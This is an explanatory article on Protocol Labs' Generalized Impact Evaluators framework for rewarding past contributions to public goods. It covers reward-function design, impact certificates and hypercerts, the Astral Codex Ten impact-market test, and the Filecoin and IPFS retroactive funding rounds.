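# Protocol Labs' Generalized Impact Evaluators: a framework for rewarding past contributions to public goods

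## How the framework works and where it came from

An impact evaluator is a system for paying people for useful work after they have done it. After each set period, whoever runs the system measures the results of the work, scores each contributor and pays rewards according to the scores. Protocol Labs, a technology company that Juan Benet founded in 2014, published a general description of such systems in a white paper, *Generalized Impact Evaluators* (2023). The paper is mainly about public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay, such as basic research and free software.

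Protocol Labs had its own reasons to care about public goods. Anyone can use the software behind its first two big projects, the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) and Filecoin, without paying, but somebody has to maintain it. IPFS is a set of open rules for sharing files between computers. A computer using it requests a file by a fingerprint of the file's contents instead of a server's address, so any machine with a copy can supply it. Benet (2022), in *DeSci, independent labs, and large-scale data science*, told a conference that the original aim of IPFS was to help people distribute data for science. Filecoin is a storage network with its own currency, FIL, which people earn by offering disk space.

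Suppose a software library would cost $20,000 to write and would save a thousand firms $100 each. The library is worth five times its cost, but no single firm gains by paying for it, and each does best if another firm pays. The usual remedy is a grant. Network Goods, the Protocol Labs team that worked on funding, argued that grants that only cover costs give nobody a strong reason to attempt work with a large but uncertain payoff, because the grantee gets the same money whether the result is modest or enormous. The team also thought that bounties for reaching milestones put too much risk on small contributors. If people could count on a later reward that grew with the observed result, they and their early backers would have a reason to take the risk.

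Past work is also easier to judge, at least in part. The reader of a proposal has to guess whether the team will finish, whether anyone will use the result and how much that use will matter. Two years later, the first two are known, but the third still takes judgement because it depends on what the users would have done otherwise. Benet pointed out in the same talk that people often don't realise how valuable a piece of work was until long afterwards, so a funder who looks back too soon loses much of the advantage.

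Protocol Labs' *Generalized Impact Evaluators, A year of experiments and theory* (2023), an announcement published two days after the paper, credits the term "impact evaluator" to Benet and Evan Miyazono. Miyazono led Network Goods in 2022 and had earlier led Protocol Labs' research group, according to his Devcon conference biography, *Evan Miyazono*. Their idea drew on the automatic rewards that blockchains pay to the people who run them, and on retroactive funding, which the blockchain project Optimism had adopted. The paper followed a year of small trials. In one, Frehlich reported in *A Public Goods Experiment on Filecoin* (2022), the team used a vote to reward past contributors to Filecoin's code. Protocol Labs presented the paper as its funding team's work, meant to provide a standard language for such systems and a practical way to build them, with a more robust theory still to come.

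The name has since caused trouble because in development economics an impact evaluation is a study that estimates a program's causal effect, and its results don't routinely determine anyone's pay. *A Collection of MER-Iters*, a working document, cites this clash as its reason for trying out a different name. According to Beacon Labs' *Impact Evaluator Research Retreat 2025 Participation Report*, some participants at a 2025 research retreat in Iceland wanted to switch to MERIT, for Measure, Evaluate, Reward and Iterate.

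### Four parts and a formula

LXDAO, a blockchain community that published notes on the paper, gives the model in two lines:

IE = {r, e, m, S}

R = r(e(m(S)))

R is the reward and S is the scope. The second line reads from the inside out. The measurement function m turns what happened within the scope into indicators, the evaluation function e turns the indicators into a score for each contributor, and the reward function r turns the scores into payments. Because each function uses only the output of the one before, a designer can replace the judges without rewriting the payment rule. Benet's version of the loop, which the data-storage project Ceramic reproduced as a few lines of pseudocode, has the same three steps but takes "the world" as its input. The paper uses S instead, so the designer has to specify which part of the world counts.

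Take an invented case. A foundation wants better documentation for a free program, and has money to give away every six months.

Setting the scope means deciding who can earn rewards, for what, and over what period. The foundation might admit any project that published documentation between January and June. It could measure actions, such as pages written, which are quick to observe but easy to inflate. It could also measure outcomes, such as users who got the program working, which better reflect a project's value but may appear only after the period has closed. *Light lit review on Hypercerts and Impact Evaluators*, by members of Govrn, a project for tracking contributions to online organisations, notes that an evaluator can use both. It also records the advice to pursue several objectives at once to make the system harder for bad actors to exploit. Eligibility rules also need to account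 for people who open many accounts. Ceramic's answer was to start with a short list of trusted accounts and add newcomers as members vouch for them.

In LXDAO's account, measurement pairs an objective with an indicator. The foundation's objective is that new users succeed, and its indicator might be the number who complete the installation guide. Measurement requires judgement even when a computer does the counting. *Impact Evaluators*, a practitioner's working notes, gives the example of a data service that counts only GitHub accounts with more than five commits (recorded changes to code) as developers. A community may disagree with that threshold, and a project whose contributors each make a few large changes would look smaller than it is.

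The evaluation function returns a list of contributors and their scores. People, organisations or formulas can assign the scores. When several do, the final score is a weighted sum, with weights that come from expert advice. If a usage formula gives a software guide 80 points, a panel gives it 40, and the panel counts for three times as much, the guide's final score is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. Evaluation also has to determine who caused what. If the guide became popular in the same month that the software became easier to install, someone must decide how to divide the credit, because the notation doesn't specify how.

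The reward function turns the 50 into something the project wants, which may be money, a token, voting shares or recognition. In July the foundation runs the whole process again. The prospect of another round leads people to write documentation now, whereas a one-off surprise prize would please past authors but change little else. Network Goods' *IPFS Impact Evaluator Round 1* includes this aim in its definition of an impact evaluator, which assesses the value of a system's output in order to drive or refine the system.

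Many systems fit this description. *A Collection of MER-Iters* sorts eBay ratings, university rankings, credit scores and elections into the same columns. The vocabulary is therefore useful for comparing systems, but a system can be called an "impact evaluator" whether or not it works.

### Bitcoin as an impact evaluator

One of the paper's examples is Bitcoin, a digital currency that has paid rewards by a published rule since 2009. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to Bitcoin's shared ledger by making enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle. One of them guesses right about every ten minutes.

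LXDAO identifies the scope as the Bitcoin network over one ten-minute interval, and the measurement as each miner's hashrate, or how fast it makes guesses. It identifies the evaluation as the probability that the miner contributes the next block, and the reward as the block reward, which is newly created bitcoin (the subsidy) plus the block's transaction fees.

The subsidy has been 3.125 BTC since April 2024. A miner with 2% of the network's computing power therefore earns, on average, 0.02 × 3.125 = 0.0625 BTC per block before fees, or about 9 BTC over a day of 144 blocks. Working alone, that miner would receive the full 3.125 BTC about once every fifty blocks, or roughly every eight hours, and nothing for the other blocks.

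Bitcoin fits the framework a little less neatly than it seems to, because its software never measures anyone's hashrate. It checks whether a submitted block is valid, and the lottery makes payments proportional to computing power in the long run. *A Collection of MER-Iters* treats hashrate as the measurement, as LXDAO does, but treats the network's validity check as the evaluation. Which version is right matters little, but since the two descriptions divide even a fully public system differently, the boundary between m and e is unlikely to be sharp in messier cases.

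Bitcoin's more serious problem is its electricity use. In *Transcription*, the published text of a 2022 talk to builders of public goods, Benet traced this to the block reward and the price of bitcoin. The network issues about 450 new coins a day whatever the miners do. If the price doubles, those coins are worth twice as much, and miners can justify spending up to roughly twice as much on machines and power to win them. The software then makes the puzzle harder to keep blocks ten minutes apart, so the extra electricity produces no extra coins. Benet called this "kind of an accident" and likened a badly designed evaluator to Mickey Mouse with the brooms. *Impact Evaluators* drew a general lesson from the same case, that these systems are powerful, overfit to what they measure, and can turn into "Externalities Maximizers".

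The expense of Bitcoin mining protects the ledger, since anyone who wants to rewrite it has to outspend the honest miners. But the reward rule doesn't account for the harm that the power use does to everyone else, and nobody can simply add a term for it. Filecoin uses the same kind of block reward with storage capacity as the indicator, so at least some of the spending it encourages goes into disks that can hold somebody's data.

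### What the reward function does

The documentation foundation has $1,000 to divide among three projects that scored 60, 30 and 10. A linear rule pays them $600, $300 and $100. If the foundation instead pays in proportion to the square of each score, the squares are 3,600, 900 and 100, which add up to 4,600, and the payments are about $783, $196 and $22. The first project now earns four times as much as the second, although its score is only twice as high.

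Paying by the square of the score can encourage ambitious work. Suppose a team is choosing between a routine manual that will certainly score 10 and an ambitious one with a one-in-ten chance of scoring 100 and otherwise nothing. At a fixed price per point, both have the same expected reward, and most people would take the safe option. If the reward is based on the square of the score, the ambitious manual is worth ten times as much on average (a tenth of 10,000, against 100). A steep curve therefore suits the framework, which is meant to reward high-upside, high-uncertainty work. However, it also magnifies any mistake in the top scores and lets projects gain by merging. If the second and third projects present themselves as one project scoring 40, their joint payment rises from about $217 to about $308 without any new work.

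The rule for dividing the money is a separate choice from the total amount. Suppose a fourth project arrives with a score of 50.

| Score | Fixed pool, linear: before → after | Fixed pool, squared: before → after | $10 per point: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $600 → $400 | $783 → $507 | $600 → $600 |
| 30 | $300 → $200 | $196 → $127 | $300 → $300 |
| 10 | $100 → $67 | $22 → $14 | $100 → $100 |
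| 50 (new) | $333 | $352 | $500 |
| Total bill | $1,000 → $1,000 | $1,000 → $1,000 | $1,000 → $1,500 |

With a fixed pool and a linear rule, the first three projects each lose a third of their reward even though their work is as good as before. This gives them a reason to keep newcomers out and little reason to help one another. Paying a fixed price per point removes that problem but raises the foundation's bill by half. It also means that only the funder loses money when scores are inflated, so contributors can all inflate their scores together. In a fixed pool, an inflated score takes money from the other contributors, who may therefore object.

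In the 2022 talk, Benet proposed letting the total payout grow with the improvement in whatever the evaluator measures, which makes the game positive-sum because contributors can all gain at once. According to the Govrn notes, the paper also offers a way around the finite pool, which is to release more of it when people cooperate. Larger payouts need a source of money, and LXDAO records the paper's suggestion of directing some of the value created back into the reward pool. Bitcoin can do this because it pays in its own currency. The number of new coins is fixed, but each coin may be worth more if the network becomes more useful. The documentation foundation has no such channel. Its readers pay nothing, so better documentation brings in no money, and the foundation still has the funding problem that made documentation a public good.

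### The paper's advice to designers

Much of the advice that LXDAO records concerns whether people or machines should do the evaluating. Bitcoin, as an evaluator, was hard to set up, costs little to operate and adapts badly. A round for IPFS contributors in which experts voted was easy to set up and adaptable but expensive to run. A small program called DocsDocs, which relied on user surveys, cost little to run and was in the middle on setup and adaptability. The choice therefore depends partly on how many rounds the designer expects to hold. If an automatic system costs $50,000 to build and $1,000 a round, and a panel costs $5,000 to assemble and $10,000 a round, the two break even after five rounds. If the goal changed after the third round, that calculation would no longer hold. This part of the advice is based on actual cases, two of which Protocol Labs ran itself, though LXDAO gives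 the costs only as low, medium or high. The rule of taking no more than an hour of each expert's time also comes from experience, in the IPFS round.

*Impact Evaluators* adds that the easier a result is to verify, the less human judgement an evaluator needs. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, while checking whether an experiment replicates may take a laboratory months. One of the Govrn writers doubted that a single goal with a numerical indicator suits most online organisations, arguing that impact there is subjective. Govrn preferred to let members value contributions directly and work out the implied impact afterwards. The drawback is that impact worked out from the rewards can't be used to check whether those rewards were right.

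The advice on transparency involves a tradeoff between predictability and resistance to gaming. A public, stable formula is the most powerful kind because people can plan around it. Ceramic likewise argued that participants can then reason about rewards long into the future. Bitcoin offers some support, since LXDAO notes that loans and other financing for mining are abundant, and lenders presumably like being able to predict what a miner will earn. But a public formula is also easier to study for weaknesses. The suggested alternative is to recalibrate the formula over time while keeping enough of it fixed that people still trust it. How much should stay fixed is still debated, and Bitcoin's example can't resolve the question because Bitcoin hardly ever recalibrates anything except the difficulty of the mining puzzle.

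The paper also recommends a lower and an upper limit on what any one contributor can receive. *Implementing Generalized Impact Evaluators Through Network-Based Attribution*, a later restatement of the model, lists capped curves and minimum scores among a designer's options. With a cap of $500, the leading project in the linear example loses $100, which the foundation can keep for the next round or divide among the other two. The cap limits the damage from one wrong or manipulated score. It also limits the large rewards that the squared rule was meant to provide, so a designer who wants to encourage long shots should set it high or leave it out.

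The last piece of advice is to accept that up to about 10% of rewards may go to work that did not deserve them. For example, if catching the last $50 of undeserved payments would take $80 of reviewers' time, the foundation should let the $50 go. The 10% figure looks like a rule of thumb, since LXDAO records no measurement behind it. It is also hard to apply, because the designer cannot tell from an evaluator's own scores which rewards were wasted, and would need a second, independent judgement of at least a sample of the work.

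## Retroactive funding and impact certificates compared with the framework

The idea of paying for good work once its results are known predates Protocol Labs' framework. *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions at least five independent inventions under five names, starting with a New Zealand economist's "social impact bonds" in 1988. Two of the others closely resemble the impact evaluator: Paul Christiano's certificates of impact, and the retroactive public goods funding that Vitalik Buterin and Optimism proposed in 2021.

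### Certificates of impact

Christiano (2014), in *Certificates of impact*, suggested that anyone who does something good could declare that they own a certificate for it and then sell the certificate. People who use the system treat owning a certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so a donor should be indifferent between spending $100 to do something and paying someone else $100 for the certificate for it. A certificate is valid only if it comes from the people who did the work and no other certificate exists for that work.

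Buying an impact certificate is in effect making a grant if the donor buys it before the work starts, or awarding a prize if they buy it afterwards. Donors can also mix the two, say by buying a third in advance and the rest later. In Christiano's example, investors pay for a malaria vaccine project and receive shares of its certificate, which they sell to a philanthropist if the vaccine works. The certificate has no official value, because each buyer judges the work separately.

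Christiano also pointed out a drawback: certificates for similar work would tend to sell at similar prices, even when some of the work was very cheap or would have happened anyway. If particle physicists produce a little cosmology as a by-product, cosmology funders could pay for research that their money did nothing to bring about. Christiano guessed that this would matter less than the benefit of encouraging cheap, useful work that nobody currently has a reason to do.

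### Optimism's proposal

Optimism runs a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and earns fees from them. In *Retroactive public goods funding* (2021), Jinglan Wang and colleagues committed Optimism's profits from ordering transactions to experiments in funding public goods. They argued that start-ups attract money and talent partly because founders and investors can hope for an "exit", such as a sale of the company, while people who write free software have no comparable payoff to hope for.

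Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote the part of the proposal that describes the mechanism. Its premise is that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". A body called the Results Oracle would reward projects that had already proved useful. An early version might consist of 20 to 50 hand-picked contributors with technical skills. The oracle could pay one person, a group with agreed shares, or the holders of a project's tradable tokens.

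With tokens, the oracle would pay by setting a minimum price. If it awarded $100,000 to a project with 10,000 tokens, it would offer to buy any of them for $10. If it awarded another $50,000 before anyone had sold, it would raise the offer to $15. Holders who expected a better price from another funder could wait.

Buterin's tokens serve much the same purpose as Christiano's certificates, but most of their value depends on one known buyer, the oracle. That makes the reward easier to predict, provided investors understand how the buyer decides. Buterin left the oracle's design largely open, calling it a very complicated problem best approached by trial and revision.

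*Generalized Impact Evaluators* works on that open problem by dividing the oracle's job into four parts. Protocol Labs' announcement of the paper lists Buterin's proposal as further reading but doesn't mention Christiano's certificates. An impact evaluator can work without them.

An evaluator decides how much past work earns, while a certificate records who owns the claim to the money. Bitcoin pays miners without certificates, and a philanthropist can buy a certificate without a formal evaluator. The documentation foundation from the earlier example could use both. Suppose an author sells 40% of a guide's certificate to a backer in January. In July, the foundation scores the guide by its usual rule and awards it $500, of which the author gets $300 and the backer $200.

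### Hypercerts

Protocol Labs developed its own version of the impact certificate, the hypercert, at about the same time as the white paper. David Dalrymple introduced it at the company's Funding the Commons conference series. Miyazono, then head of Network Goods, presented it at Devcon in 2022 in *HyperCerts for Regenerative Cryptoeconomics*.

A hypercert turns Christiano's loose declaration into a record with fixed fields. For the documentation project it might look like this:

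| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Contributors | The guide's two authors |
| Scope of work | Writing an installation guide |
| Period of work | January to June |
| Scope of impact | New users who get the program running |
| Period of impact | The eighteen months from January |
| Owner's rights | Public display of the certificate; any later reward |

The separate dates matter because a guide that takes six months to write may be useful for years. The rights also need to be specified, since owning a hypercert doesn't by itself oblige anyone to pay. Contributors can sell all or part of a hypercert, before or after the work, privately or at auction. They can also divide a long project by period. *Light lit review on Hypercerts and Impact Evaluators* gives the example of successive certificates for work on IPFS that add up to its creation.

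Protocol Labs wanted a common record that funders and evaluators could use without agreeing on a voting method or a price. It also argued that later payment encourages honest evaluation. Once a grant has been spent, neither the recipient nor the funder wants to hear that it achieved little, but a funder who hasn't yet paid wants to know if the work achieved little. This is a good argument about buyers, but certificate sellers still want a flattering assessment.

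A precise record of work doesn't establish what the work was worth. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues concluded that hypercerts solve the accounting problem but not the evaluation bottleneck. *Retro Conference*, a proposal for peer review of finished projects, attributes the absence of a market to a lack of trusted verification. An impact evaluator could supply the missing judgement of worth if people trusted it.

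Some descriptions of hypercerts have also become narrower. Protocol Labs allowed them to cover future work, but Gitcoin's *Impact Certificates (Hypercerts)* describes contributors finishing the work before they create the certificate. Used that way, a hypercert can help reward a project but can't raise the money to start it.

### How a later reward can pay for work now

Suppose a project needs 30 to get started and has a 40% chance of earning a reward of 100. An investor who pays 30 for the whole claim expects to receive 0.4 × 100 = 40, for an expected profit of 10. The team can start work, and the eventual funder pays nothing if the project fails.

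The investor must believe that the funder will pay. If the funder has a one-in-four chance of running out of money or changing its priorities before then, the claim is worth only 0.75 × 40 = 30, and the expected profit disappears. Unpredictable judging has a similar effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* suggested that funders publish what they would have paid for a list of past projects, so that investors could see how funders judge them.

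Investors must also be able to absorb losses. The buyer of this claim has a 60% chance of losing the whole investment. Even someone who buys ten independent claims like it, for 300 in total, has about a 17% chance of losing money overall, so ordinary savers might reasonably stay away.

The funder gains from this arrangement only if investors are better than it is at choosing projects, or can find and check them at lower cost. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of malaria projects that cost $1 million each and produce $5 million of benefit if they succeed. A funder that picks successes a quarter of the time spends $4 million per success, while an investor who picks them half the time spends $2 million. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. But if everyone can see that a project is good, the market mainly raises the price the funder pays, and the extra goes to the founders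 or to whichever investor bought first.

### The Astral Codex Ten and Manifold test

In 2023 Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, tried the idea on projects related to forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, they promised to spend three times what investors put in, up to $20,000, and to divide the money among projects in proportion to their judged value. They admitted only accredited investors, who under US rules must have a high income or more than $1 million in assets. They also promised to refund up to $20,000 if the scheme itself broke down, for instance because the government objected. Astral Codex Ten later announced that an anonymous donor had offered another $20,000, which Alexander would use only if there were enough good projects.

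Investors bought shares in March, and the projects had until September to produce something. Astral Codex Ten published the results in October. Investors had put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges valued each one, and the organisers based their offers on the median. The medians totalled $21,125, and at those prices only one project would have made its investors a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, a student forecasting tournament and a betting calculator, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

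Investors did worse than those totals suggest, because founders who had kept shares received part of the money. Founders' shares in the tournament and the calculator alone were worth $4,324, so investors as a group got back at most about $26,800, a loss of at least 19%. Some loss was likely from the start, since they had put $33,220 into a market with only $20,000 guaranteed at the end.

The choice of projects is therefore more informative than the overall loss. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidising prediction markets on Polymarket, and the judges struggled to see what this added to the many markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of forecasts, which the judges later valued at $6,000. Its founder had valued it at $20,000, a price at which investors would have lost money, and built it anyway. An ordinary grant could have covered the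 costs. The biggest success, a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, turned a $300 investment into $7,500. Its teacher had sold every share and so was entitled to none of the gain, although Alexander offered to discuss covering other expenses.

An attempt to build a certificate market for investigative journalism in India was still unfinished in September, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. One judge recommended $50,000 and the other four recommended far less. The median was $1,000, but the mean would have been at least $10,000. Alexander let the holders choose between $1,000 immediately and a later payment of $0 to $10,000, depending on the result.

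Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. It showed that the transactions could work, but the organisers disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which Alexander considered "pretty damning". Manifold's co-organiser gave it 6 in a comment on Astral Codex Ten and wanted more frequent evaluations. The test had no comparison group of ordinary grants, so it can't show whether the market funded better work than Alexander would have chosen alone. The organisers later tried a larger version. Manifund, the site that hosted the test, lists 86 projects in a 2024 round, for which four outside charitable funds joined Alexander's own grants program as possible buyers.

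### Projects that might do harm

Forecasting tournaments and podcasts are unlikely to do much damage, but in other fields a failed project can leave the world worse off while its investors lose only what they paid. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected social value is 10 − 45 = −35. If a later funder pays for the good and ignores the harm, the investors expect a reward of 10 before costs. They would profit on average by funding the project for 5, even if everyone agreed it was a bad idea.

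Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They worried most about fields such as virology, where one project could cause a catastrophe. They acknowledged that ordinary grants have a related weakness, since a bad project needs only one funder who likes it, but thought a certificate market makes this much worse because investors can also bet on a lucky outcome. They thought launching such markets was probably harmful on balance at the time.

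One remedy is to cap the funder's payment at the project's expected value when it began. The example project would then earn nothing even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that this would work, since hindsight makes a lucky gamble look wiser than it was and a single careless funder can keep the certificate's price high. A strict cap would also discourage good projects that are unlikely to succeed. A harmless project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value has an expected value of 10. If success earns only 10, its expected reward is 1, and hardly anyone will finance it. A funder could instead use the initial estimate only to exclude bad gambles and reward the others for the full value they produce, but somebody would still have to make the estimate.

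A commenter, Harsimony, proposed that each project post a deposit, which the funder could destroy if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of just over 11 would wipe out the backers' expected gain, and a deposit of 50 would make their expected result match society's. Deposits work for moderate, visible harms, but nobody can post one large enough to cover a pandemic, and large deposits would discourage worthwhile risks. Another commenter preferred compulsory insurance, which would let insurers estimate the danger in advance. A fair premium in the example would be 45, far more than the expected reward, but the team would have to buy the policy before starting work. Betting against the certificate doesn't help, because its price is a correct forecast of the reward and anyone doing so would lose money on average.

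Denis, Dony and Matt, who were running a small certificate market, relied more on controlling entry. They could hide individual certificates, require approval before listing or shut the site down. They also argued that prize contests create the same incentive and don't routinely cause disasters. That comparison is somewhat reassuring about small markets, but less so about one large enough to attract professional investors. *Dawn's (Denis's) Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, an imagined debate with Ofer, concedes that expert curators might also approve a reckless project because it had already turned out well. Curation seems to me the most practical of these safeguards for a small market, but it requires some of the advance judgement that retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

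The white paper's formula allows for penalties, because its notation doesn't restrict the reward function r to non-negative values. It is less clear whether penalties were intended. LXDAO's notes list "negative, zero, positive sum functions" among the types of reward function, but the phrase most naturally describes whether the participants' total gains shrink, stay level or grow, rather than whether someone who does harm is fined. The notes also give no method for collecting a fine. Blockchain systems can confiscate a deposit but can't pursue anyone for more than that.

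dwddao and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in their later research agenda, on the grounds that retrospective funding can only reward. They suggested "allocation bonds", with which early funders would stake money on their choices and lose it if later evaluation found little impact. Such a bond would punish poor judgement, but the most a funder could lose would still be the stake, however much harm the project did.

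## Trials in which people judged past work

From 2022, Protocol Labs ran four small trials of its own impact evaluators: a pilot on Filecoin's code, two rounds for IPFS projects, and DocsDocs. It later helped pay for FIL-RetroPGF, a larger program whose organisers took their model from Optimism. People did the scoring in all of these programs, usually by voting.

### The pilot on Filecoin's code

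The Network Goods team's first trial rewarded pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The scope was the pull requests that a few Filecoin repositories accepted between January and March 2022 from people Protocol Labs didn't fund. The measurement was little more than a list of 22 of them, including 17 for Lotus, a program for running Filecoin. Six Protocol Labs contributors and twelve Filecoin storage providers evaluated them by quadratic voting. The reward was a share of 600 FIL in proportion to the votes.

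FIL fell from more than $15 to about $8 during the month the team used to average the exchange rate, so the 600 FIL was worth roughly $7,000. According to Frehlich, the overhead was $15,000 for voting software plus about 120 hours of work, including an hour from each voter. If an hour is worth $50, the overhead was about $21,000, or three times the amount given away. A second round could have reused the software, but even with half the preparation time, the labour would have cost about $3,400.

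The team also made the pool too large. It set the size by estimating the hours behind the work, applying a contractor's rate and adjusting for impact. After launch it removed about half of the pull requests because Protocol Labs had already rewarded them, which left smaller changes sharing too much money. The team had decided the scope and pool size without the maintainers to save them time, but the maintainers turned out to be willing to help with both.

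Frehlich concluded that a vote like this is efficient only if it is held regularly and has much more money to distribute. The team expected later rounds to be cheaper but chose not to repeat the vote, because the method seemed better suited to larger uses. The team planned to look for other ways to reward Filecoin's volunteers, who contribute much besides code.

### Quadratic voting and very unequal work

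In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and the votes they give a project equal the square root of the credits they spend on it. A voter who spends 64 credits on one project and 36 on another gives them 8 and 6 votes. If this were the only voter, the projects would get about $343 and $257 of a $600 pool divided in proportion to votes, compared with $384 and $216 if it were divided in proportion to credits.

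Because the number of votes is the square root of the credits spent, each extra vote for a project takes more credits than the last. The sixth takes 11 credits and the eighth takes 15, so voters should buy many votes only where they care a lot. In theory, someone who thinks one project is worth 1.78 times as much as another will spend about 76 credits on it and 24 on the other, which gives votes in that ratio. But a voter who divides credits in the proportions they want for the money will get a more even split than they wanted.

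This matters more when a few contributions are worth far more than the rest. Suppose one change to Filecoin is worth a hundred times as much as another. A voter who spends 99 credits on the first and 1 on the second gives the first about 10 votes and the second 1. To give the first 100 times as many votes, the voter would have to spend 10,000 times as many credits on it.

Frehlich reported that quadratic voting had this kind of shortcoming in the pilot and said the team would look at quadratic funding, which squares each project's total votes. With quadratic funding, 100 credits count as 100 if they come from one supporter and as 400 if four supporters give 25 each. This restores larger differences between projects, but it favours work that many voters know about over work that a few experts value highly.

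### The IPFS rounds and DocsDocs

In the first IPFS round, Protocol Labs moved from judging single code changes to judging whole projects. It said experts would judge which contributions had been most valuable to IPFS between October 2021 and October 2022. According to LXDAO, experts and community members recommended projects, and the organisers cut the list to 30. Fifteen experts, whose identities the organisers had checked, then scored the projects in a blind quadratic vote. The projects shared a fixed pool of FIL in proportion to their scores, though LXDAO's notes don't give the pool's size.

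Each expert had an hour to judge 30 projects, or about two minutes per project. That is enough time to confirm an existing opinion but hardly enough to study an unfamiliar project. The suggested size for later rounds was 15 to 25 experts and 20 to 40 projects.

The second round took place in April 2023, three months after the white paper. It covered the previous six months, and the people who had submitted projects also did the voting. According to Protocol Labs' *Impact Evaluator*, they had six days to vote, and the results were due at a meeting in Brussels four days later. Builders know the field and don't have to be recruited separately, but they are also rivals if the pool is fixed. Under quadratic voting, a selfish builder can give rivals fewer votes by concentrating credits on one project. Spreading 100 credits evenly over 25 other projects produces 50 votes, while giving them all to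 one produces only 10.

DocsDocs had users judge software documentation that projects launched over three months. The organisers collected links to the finished documents and used a survey tool to measure a net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiastic users minus the percentage of unhappy ones. LXDAO lists no reward for DocsDocs. One lesson was that such a system needs a critical mass of voters. For example, if five of ten users are enthusiastic and two are unhappy, the score is 30. Two enthusiastic votes from the writer's friends could raise it to 42, but they would barely change a score based on a thousand users.

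### Three larger rounds on Optimism's model

FIL-RetroPGF began in 2024. Its organisers say their mission is to fund contributions to Filecoin using an "Optimism-style" method, so the rounds fit the white paper's four parts but are not direct applications of it.

In Round 1, the scope was any impact on Filecoin between October 2023 and March 2024, even from software written ten years earlier. The measurements were mostly what applicants wrote about themselves and the links they supplied. Badgeholders were the evaluators. According to FIL-RetroPGF's *Badgeholder Selection*, donors invited more than 30 of them, each in proportion to its donation. Protocol Labs had given 89% of the money, so it could choose about nine in ten of those invited.

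Under FIL-RetroPGF's *Badgeholder Manual*, each voter had 100 votes and could give at most 16 to any project. A project needed votes from five people to qualify, and its score was the mean of the votes it received. Projects that qualified earned about 837 FIL per point.

FIL-RetroPGF's *Funding and Expenses Breakdown* shows that the organisers raised 224,000 FIL and awarded 197,120 of it, worth just under $1 million at their rate of $5 per FIL. The remaining 12% went to the foundation that held the money, the software team, the organisers and the cost of hiring a program manager. These costs were far lower relative to the awards than the pilot's, although the accounts leave out donated analysis and the voters' time.

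| Round | Period of impact | FIL awarded | Projects paid | Largest award | Median award | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2023 to March 2024 | 197,120 | 99 | 4,365 | 1,925 | 2.3 |
| 2 | April to September 2024 | 270,300 | 97 | 14,646 | 1,987 | 7.4 |
| 3 | From November 2024 | 510,000 | 91 | 20,709 | 4,960 | 4.2 |

These totals come from the program's accounts and award tables, but other sources give different figures. Date (2025), in *Filecoin RetroPGF Round 3*, gives 300,000 FIL for Round 2, which was the announced pool, but the awards FIL-RetroPGF lists add up to about 270,300 FIL. For Round 3, Gitcoin's *Filecoin RetroPGF* says the whole announced pool of 585,000 FIL was paid, but the listed awards add up to 510,000 FIL. Overhead probably explains most of both gaps.

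In Round 2, a project's score was the sum of its votes instead of their mean, and voters assigned amounts of FIL instead of percentages. The voting software also shuffled the list of projects for each voter, which removed an advantage for projects with names early in the alphabet.

The organisers of FIL-RetroPGF also added a less sensible rule. They told applicants that they would ask badgeholders to multiply a project's score by 1.25 if the project showcased its work and promoted the round, for which a tweet was enough. If two projects were equally valuable and only one promoted the round, it would get about 56% of their combined award. If both did, neither would gain anything. The organisers argued that publicity for public goods funding was itself valuable to the ecosystem. They may be right, but a project with a higher score earned more for the same tweet.

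In Round 3, Date announced that the organisers would recommend prioritising projects that had measurably increased use of the network, while still recognising work not reflected in such figures. By early 2026 the organisers had published awards to 91 projects and listed another eight at zero. The pool was much larger in FIL than in Round 1, but FIL had since lost more than half its dollar value, which cancelled most or all of the increase.

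### Flat awards and overlapping claims

The largest award in Round 1 was only about twice the median, which Cervone called a "peanut butter spread" in *Reflections on Filecoin's first round of RetroPGF*. Cervone was one of the voters and co-founded Open Source Observer, which collects data on open-source projects.

The voting rules partly explain this. Cervone voted on 47 projects, and a badgeholder who spread 100 votes over that many could give each only about two. Most projects received many ones, twos and threes, and few votes were above ten. The organisers wanted something like this, and said in their FIL-RetroPGF briefing for voters that they chose the settings to make a "smooth and equitable distribution" likely.

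Taking the mean flattened the awards further because it ignored how many people supported a project. In FIL-RetroPGF's spreadsheet of results, eight people gave IPFSNEWS.CN a total of 35 votes, an average of 4.38, and it received 3,663 FIL. Sixteen people gave Banyan Storage 40 votes, but it received 2,093 FIL because its average was lower. If a ninth supporter had given IPFSNEWS.CN a single vote, its average would have dropped to 4 and its award by about 9%.

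The same spreadsheet shows roughly how Round 1 would have turned out under Round 2's rule. The random-number service drand would have come first with 95 total votes, against 22 for the median project. The ratio of the top project to the median would have been 4.3 instead of 2.3. In Round 2 it was 7.4, so the change of rule could account for a good part of the wider spread, but not all of it.

Cervone's more serious complaint was that awards had little relation to the amount of work behind the projects. Cervone measured work in "developer months", counting one for each month in which a person made more than three recorded changes to a repository. Across the 60 projects that Open Source Observer could match to code, developer months varied far more than awards did. A team with 72 developer months and an award of 5,000 FIL would get about 69 FIL per developer month, while a team with 36 and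 an award of 4,000 FIL would get about 111.

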